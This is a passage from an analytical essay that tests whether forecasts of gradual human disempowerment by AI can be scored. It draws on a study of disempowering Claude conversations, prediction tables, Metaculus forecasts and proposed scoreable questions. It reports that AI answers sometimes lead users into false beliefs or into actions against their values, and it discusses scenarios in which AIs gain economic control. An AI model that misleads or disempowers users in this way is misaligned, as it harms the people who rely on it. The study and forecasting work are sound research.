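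The researchers found one such problem themselves when they asked Claude to flag users who treated it as an authority. The second most common type of flagged conversation was the reverse, in which users made Claude call them "Master". The researchers warn readers not to take their rates as precise.

### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

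The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, and the researchers couldn't identify its cause. Users may have moved towards riskier subjects, although the rates also rose within those subjects. They may also have grown more comfortable discussing their problems with Claude.

Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations that have the potential to disempower someone, even if people used the models in the same way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a new model cuts the complaints to 150, the total falls to 750, and the same 50 conversations go from 5 per cent of the sample to 6.7 per cent. The trend is therefore weak evidence that AI was taking more influence from people.

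Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Their ratings were below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Davidson expects people who fall for manipulative AI to do visibly badly and others to learn from them. The low ratings after regretted actions are consistent with that, but the ratings from people with false beliefs suggest that some users won't notice the harm. The ratings don't show whether the people around those users will notice it.

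High ratings matter because developers use human feedback to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested whether optimizing for human preferences encourages disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and used a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, to select one. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers selected.

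A clear increase would have supported the 2025 paper's claim that AI will follow existing harmful incentives more effectively. The actual result is mild evidence against one version of that claim, in which training on human preferences steadily makes AI more disempowering. It also suggests that such training won't remove the problem. The program used to judge the answers sometimes rated nearly identical ones differently, so the test could have missed a small effect.

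The researchers stated one hypothesis that could have failed. They expected disempowerment to be more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. The data mostly supported this, though they had chosen these four factors partly because the factors stood out in early analyses. They didn't say what rate or trend would count against gradual disempowerment.

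### From single users to societal systems

No rate in the study could have been strong evidence against the 2025 paper, because its claim doesn't require individual users to be deceived or to act against their values. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could occur "either with or without" much situational disempowerment. People could therefore suffer a severe loss of influence over the economy and the state even if the rate were low, or keep that influence even if it were high. The likelihood ratio, as described earlier, is close to 1 in both cases.

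Sharma and colleagues' definition leaves out most of what the 2025 paper is about. It counts people as empowered if they think clearly and act on their own values within their circumstances, however narrow those are. A prisoner can meet this standard, and so can a former accountant who knows that software has replaced her and that her government no longer needs her taxes, and who writes an honest letter of protest that nobody reads.

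The two kinds of disempowerment can differ widely in software development. It accounted for about 40 per cent of the conversations, and its rate of disempowerment potential was close to zero, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for relationships and lifestyle. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the weakest employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. A programmer can get exactly the code he asked for while his employer decides not to hire another beginner. If the company then replaces him with an AI agent, his work may no longer appear in consumer chat data.

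The political influence of harm to individuals also depends partly on whether it pushes them in the same direction. Suppose AI misleads one in every 1,000 voters in a country with 10 million voters. Those 10,000 people could decide a close election if AI pushes them all towards the same party, but their errors will nearly cancel out if it pushes them in random directions. A slight bias that moved 2 per cent of voters the same way would matter far more, because it would affect 200,000 people, yet each conversation might look harmless. To detect that bias, researchers would have to compare the direction of AI's influence across many users, because a count of severe cases doesn't show direction.

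Each user also counts equally in the data, however many people their decisions affect. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that British members of parliament use AI to help write speeches. A minister who lets AI decide what to propose could affect more people than thousands of private users who ask it about their relationships.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two levels could be connected. They expect teams of people and AI to compete with people working alone before AI agents compete with people directly. If the mixed teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less faithfully, economically important work could drift away from what people want.

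Researchers could test this by recording team members' priorities, giving both kinds of team the same planning task, and asking independent judges which plans follow those priorities and which a town council would buy. The results would support the proposed link if the judges thought a council would choose the mixed teams' plans, but found that those plans followed the members' priorities less closely. They would count against the link if the judges thought a council would choose the mixed teams' plans and found that they followed the priorities more closely.

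## Which statements can be scored

The table below applies the five-part test for a scoreable prediction to fourteen statements, eight that describe a loss of human influence and six from critics. Thirteen come from the exchanges already described. The fourteenth is from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which models institutions whose abilities erode as they rely on AI.

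The same rules apply to both sides. A quantity counts if someone could measure it without first settling the dispute. A threshold has to be a number or a clear event. A condition counts if observers could tell when it came true. A claim that something will last forever needs no deadline, because one failure would refute it. A data source counts if suitable figures already exist, even if the speaker didn't name them.

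| Speaker | Statement | Quantity | Threshold | Deadline or condition | Data source | Rival expectation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | The labour share tends toward zero | Labour share | Missing | Missing | BLS | It settles well above zero | 3 of 5: direction only |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Wages rise, then collapse before full automation | Wages | Missing | Missing | BLS | Wages keep rising, or recover | 3 of 5: no size or date |
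| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms with strict human oversight fall behind | Profits or market share | Missing | Missing | Missing | Supervised firms keep up | 2 of 5: nobody records oversight |
| Kulveit and colleagues | States that live mainly on AI taxes neglect citizens' representation | Match between policy and public opinion | Missing | Over half of revenue comes from AI profits | Academic studies | Strong institutions survive, as in Norway | 4 of 5: needs a size |
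| Critch | 85% chance that everyone is dead by 2050 | Number of survivors | Zero | 2050 | Any survivor | Humanity survives | 5 of 5, but nobody could record a success |
| Davidad | People irrecoverably lose control within 1 to 5 years | Missing | Missing | 2030 | Missing | People have time to respond | 2 of 5: a date with nothing to measure |
| Duvenaud | Governments restrict protest when many people are idle | Freedom to protest | Missing | 30–40% of people idle | Ratings of civil liberties | Protesters change how society uses AI | 4 of 5: needs a size |
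| *Policy myopia* | Institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year | Capacity, by proxy | 8% | Every year | Missing | Missing | 3 of 5: an assumption, not a forecast |
| Cowen | Checks and balances last forever | Missing | Missing | Forever | Missing | Competition removes human control | 2 of 5: no sign of failure named |
| Davidson | People's income from capital exceeds what AIs earn | Income of people and AIs | More than half | Missing | Missing | AIs accumulate wealth | 3 of 5: no date or data |
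| Davidson | With alignment solved, total disempowerment is ten times less likely than the main alternatives | Missing | Ten times | Missing | Missing | People lose influence even with aligned AI | 2 of 5: compares probabilities, not outcomes |
| Davidson | AI is unlikely to stay partly misaligned for years | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | It does stay that way | 1 of 5: no measure of alignment |
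| Barnett | People can live well without wages if the law protects property | Living standards | Missing | Missing | Household surveys | AIs end up owning nearly everything | 3 of 5: no level or date |
| Jedlička | America, Europe and China go on adopting AI differently | Adoption rates | Missing | Missing | Business surveys | Competition makes them converge | 3 of 5: no size or date |

### What is missing

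Ten of the fourteen statements lack a threshold, which is the most common omission. Eight lack a deadline or a condition that observers could date, seven lack a data source, and four lack a quantity. Only one lacks a rival view, so the two sides disagree about what will happen but haven't said by how much.

The arguments help to explain this. An account of why governments stop listening to people they don't need gives a direction, but a threshold requires an estimate of how strong the effect is, and nobody has good evidence for one yet. A forecaster can still state a rough number with a wide margin, and six of the statements need little else. The statements about states that live on AI taxes and about protest lack only a threshold. Those about the labour share, wages, property and regional differences need a number and a date.

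Critics supply an average of 2.3 of the five parts, compared with 3.3 for the other side. This gap is not evidence of who is right. The critics were mostly replying to someone else's forecast, often in rough notes, and a different choice of fourteen statements could narrow or reverse the gap.

Critch's forecast is the only one with all five parts, which shows that a statement can be possible to score without being worth scoring.

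*Policy myopia* uses a precise rate of capacity loss, 8 per cent a year, without committing to it as a prediction. The rate comes from research on organisations, including a finding that they lose 5 to 15 per cent of their knowledge during outsourcing. The paper also tries rates from 3 to 15 per cent. If the losses compound, an institution would keep 43 per cent of its capacity after ten years at the 8 per cent rate, 74 per cent at 3 per cent and 20 per cent at 15 per cent. An agency that relied heavily on AI for ten years and kept 90 per cent of its skills would therefore fall outside that range. Such a case could become a falsifier if someone chose a test of skills and specified which agencies it applied to.

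Data cannot be used to score a prediction that does not set a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tracked how often Claude's users appeared vulnerable, and found that moderate cases rose to about 4 per cent of interactions by November 2025. Neither proponents nor critics had named a level in advance, so proponents could call that figure alarming and critics could call it small.

### When the condition is a level of AI capability

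A missing date doesn't prevent scoring if the speaker measures the deadline from an observable event, as in the earlier example about taxes on AI profits. That event can be AI reaching a given level of capability, if the speaker defines the level and gives a maximum delay.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, show how to define a level of capability. They asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about the American economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030:

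- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory.

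A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Judges could still disagree about which scenario fits best, since AI might match the rapid scenario in writing software but the slow one in washing dishes. They would have much less to argue about than if they had to decide when machines had become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", the condition in the 2025 paper.

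Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Kulveit and colleagues sometimes assume use instead, as when they write that money will stop flowing mainly to workers "if AI labor replaces human labor". A forecast that assumes only capability is bolder, because firms may take decades to use what AI can do. Economists in the survey pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took a long time to raise productivity.

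A forecast that starts from capability would also address the larger part of the disagreement, at least among economists. A survey by Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes 5.2 per cent as the share due to AI capabilities. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The survey is better evidence because it asked the same people both questions, but it covered economic outcomes and not control of the state or culture.

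Some predictions don't need a date because they compare places or professions at the same time. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a related claim, that AI erodes the knowledge people produce and share. It predicts a decline in fields where AI is accurate and people contribute mainly for practical gain, and little or no decline where licences or professional reputation keep people engaged. An equal decline in all fields, or no decline in any, would count against the theory. The 2025 paper's forecast about human oversight could take this form. Without waiting for full automation, a researcher could compare industries where the law requires a person to approve decisions with similar industries where it doesn't.

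### Conditions met by late 2026

None of the demanding conditions in the table has come true. No government gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and AI has not left 30 or 40 per cent of people idle in any country. American workers still receive more than half of the output of nonfarm businesses. Only 15 per cent of them used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. AI has also not met the rapid description in Karger and colleagues' survey, which requires robots that can work in any home and software that outperforms professionals.

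The claims that depend on these conditions are therefore untested. Stable democracies in 2026 don't count against the forecast about AI-funded states, and the success of AI companies doesn't confirm it.

Davidad's period has begun, but because he named no measure of control, its end in 2030 won't settle anything.

Economists disagree about whether the labour share has started to respond to AI. The BLS figure is at a record low, but Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global writing for Haver Analytics, finds no decline since the release of ChatGPT "when correctly measured". He adjusts for the recent surge in customs duties, which add to the measured value of what businesses produce but go to the government rather than to workers or owners. If firms produce $100 of output and pay $55 of it in wages, duties that raise measured output to $102 lower the labour share from 55 to 53.9 per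 cent, even though workers and owners still divide the original $100 as before. Prakken acknowledges that AI's effects may be hidden in particular industries or may take longer to appear.

### Forecasts that already exist

Forecasting platforms have questions with dates and data on several of the economic quantities in this dispute. The table gives Metaculus forecasts as of 18 October 2026, for 2035 unless marked otherwise. Each range covers the middle half of the combined forecast, so forecasters see a one in four chance of a result below it and the same chance of one above it.

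| Question | Median | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What will the labor share of national income (%) be in the US", 2030 | 57.8% | 54.0 to 60.4% | 35 |
| The same question, 2035 | 54.9% | 50.7 to 58.9% | 45 |
| "What will the percent change in the US employment levels be", relative to 2025 | −3.3% | −12.8 to 3.5% | 53 |
| The same, "conditional on AI benchmark stagnation" | −0.8% | −6.5 to 4.3% | 40 |
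| Change in the median hourly wage of US employees, relative to 2025 | 3.3% | −2.9 to 9.8% | 33 |
| "How many Fortune 500 companies will have fewer than 5000 employees" | 61 | 44 to 78 | 52 |
| Ratio of resources to the poverty threshold for a family at the 20th percentile | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.56 | 28 |

Metaculus' *What will the labor share of national income (%) be* uses a different measure from the BLS series, so its 2030 median, almost five points above the latest BLS figure, doesn't show that forecasters expect workers to gain. The direction is clearer, as the median drops by 2.9 points between 2030 and 2035, or about 0.6 points a year, compared with about 0.4 points a year in the BLS series since 2000. Forecasters therefore expect a somewhat faster decline than in the past, but they don't expect the labour share to come close to zero.

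The most useful design is the pair of employment questions. The median forecast is that employment will fall by 3.3 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or by 0.8 per cent if AI stops improving at roughly its 2026 level. The 2.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of further AI progress, because different groups answered the two questions. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same forecasters. No proponent or critic of gradual disempowerment has offered such a pair, although it directly addresses the problem that unions, trade and ageing also affect the figures.

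The Metaculus employment forecast also conflicts with a BLS projection of about 3 per cent growth over the next decade. Higher employment in 2035 would favour BLS, and lower employment would favour Metaculus. Turan discusses this divergence in Frazier and Turan (2026), on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. He co-wrote the 2025 paper and could easily post questions on its claims, but the forecasts in the table don't commit him to anything, because they belong to the people who made them.

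The last row of the table is relevant to absolute disempowerment. A ratio below 1 means that a family's resources, after taxes and benefits, don't cover the poverty threshold for food, clothing and shelter. Forecasters put the chance of this at slightly under 25 per cent for families at the 20th percentile in 2035, and their median forecast for the ratio is well above 1.

Older questions are less informative. Metaculus' *Will the labor share of US GDP be at least 40%* is about 2029 and has all the parts of a scoreable prediction. But the threshold is so far below current levels that almost everyone should expect a yes, and only six people had answered. Metaculus' *What will the global labor share of gross domestic product be* (2024) had 21 forecasters and an estimate of 50.7 per cent for 2030. It closed two months before the 2025 paper appeared, so it could at least serve as a baseline that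 the paper didn't influence.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and reported their median forecasts for the labour share, which was 55.5 per cent in 2025 by the survey's measure.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Moderate | Rapid | All possibilities considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 54.3% |
| 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

AI experts expected the labour share to be 40 per cent in 2050 in the rapid scenario. On average, economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance of being the best description of 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute calls the forecasts "precise, falsifiable predictions" and looks forward to learning which group is most accurate. Cowen, on his blog Marginal Revolution, expects them to remain the best available estimates for some time. This doesn't commit him to the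 numbers, but it gives proponents a published forecast to disagree with. Someone who expects the labour share to head toward zero could predict, for example, that it will be below 30 per cent in 2050 if AI meets the rapid description by 2030.

These platforms cover the economy much better than the rest of the claim. None of the questions above is about whether AIs own property, whether managers can overrule them, or whether governments still follow their citizens' wishes.

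### A sign that both sides expect

A falling labour share is a weak sign of gradual disempowerment, because economists in the survey expect the share to fall by 2050 even if AI progress is slow. A worked example with invented numbers shows how little such a sign can prove.

Suppose a reader gives gradual disempowerment a 20 per cent chance. The only alternative is harmless automation, in which AI does much of the work and people keep control. The reader watches for a sign that has a probability of 0.9 if the thesis is true and 0.7 if automation is harmless. The reader's new probability is then:

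if the sign appears: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

if it does not: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.02 / 0.26 ≈ 8%

Seeing the sign raises the reader's belief in the thesis by only four points, because harmless automation would probably have produced it too. Not seeing it lowers that belief by twelve. The absence of a weak sign can therefore lower belief more than its presence raises it, but only if the sign has a deadline. Without a deadline, nobody can record that the sign failed to appear, and each new report of it raises belief slightly.

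Collecting more weak indicators helps only to the extent that they are independent. If all eleven of the 2025 paper's indicators were independent, as weak as this one, and moved as expected, they would raise the reader's belief to about 80 per cent. But the spread of AI could move most of them together whether or not people were losing control. In the extreme case, the eleven would count as one, and the reader's belief should rise only to 24 per cent.

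A rarer sign can be much stronger evidence. If its probability were 0.6 under the thesis and 0.1 under harmless automation, seeing it would raise belief in the thesis from 20 to 60 per cent, and not seeing it would lower that belief to 10 per cent. A marked fall in governments' attention to voters after revenue shifted to AI profits might be such a sign. Proponents would take a greater risk by predicting it, since it would have a 40 per cent chance of not appearing even if they were right.

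### Three statements rewritten

The questions below restate claims from both sides in a form that a judge could settle. Their wording and thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them.

> If an agreed panel finds that the rapid scenario best describes AI at the end of 2030, will labour's share of income in US corporations be at least eight percentage points lower in 2035 than in 2026?

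The source would be the Bureau of Economic Analysis's national accounts as they stand on 31 December 2036. Leaving out taxes on production and imports deals with Prakken's objection about customs duties, and measuring a change avoids disputes about the level. A straight line between the economists' rapid forecasts for 2030 and 2050 implies a fall of about five points between 2025 and 2035. A yes would count against those forecasts, while a no would count against the view that workers will lose their income soon after machines can do their jobs. Davidson could accept either answer, because he expects most people to lose their wages but doubts that all humans will lose power.

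> By 31 December 2035, will at least three G20 countries allow an AI system to own property in its own name, with no person or human-owned company behind it?

Statutes and the judgments of each country's highest court would settle whether AIs can legally own property. If they can, that would count against Davidson, who sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own capital, although he allows that people might grant them property out of empathy. Continued legal bars to ownership would count against those who expect AIs to build up their own wealth.

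A "no" would count less against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they think people could keep their legal titles and still lose their influence, and because they list restrictions on AI ownership among their proposed remedies. The judge should therefore also record how many G20 countries have banned AI ownership. If most have, a "no" would show that governments can block this route, but not what would have happened without the bans.

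> On 31 December 2032, will at least 25 of the 100 largest listed US companies let an AI system commit more than $10 million to a single purchase, investment or contract without a person's approval?

Trades in securities and currencies would not count, because automated trading predates the current systems. The data would come from an audit of companies' written rules on who may approve spending. Someone would have to commission the audit in advance, and companies would be more willing to take part if the auditors published only the total.

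A yes answer would count against critics, such as Cowen, who expect human owners to keep control of important decisions. It wouldn't count against Davidson's view if the AI served its owners well. A no answer would count against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect strict oversight to become a serious disadvantage, if the companies that kept human approval had grown as fast as the others.

The auditors should also run the planted-error test described earlier and count a company as a yes if its managers approve more than half of the faulty recommendations.
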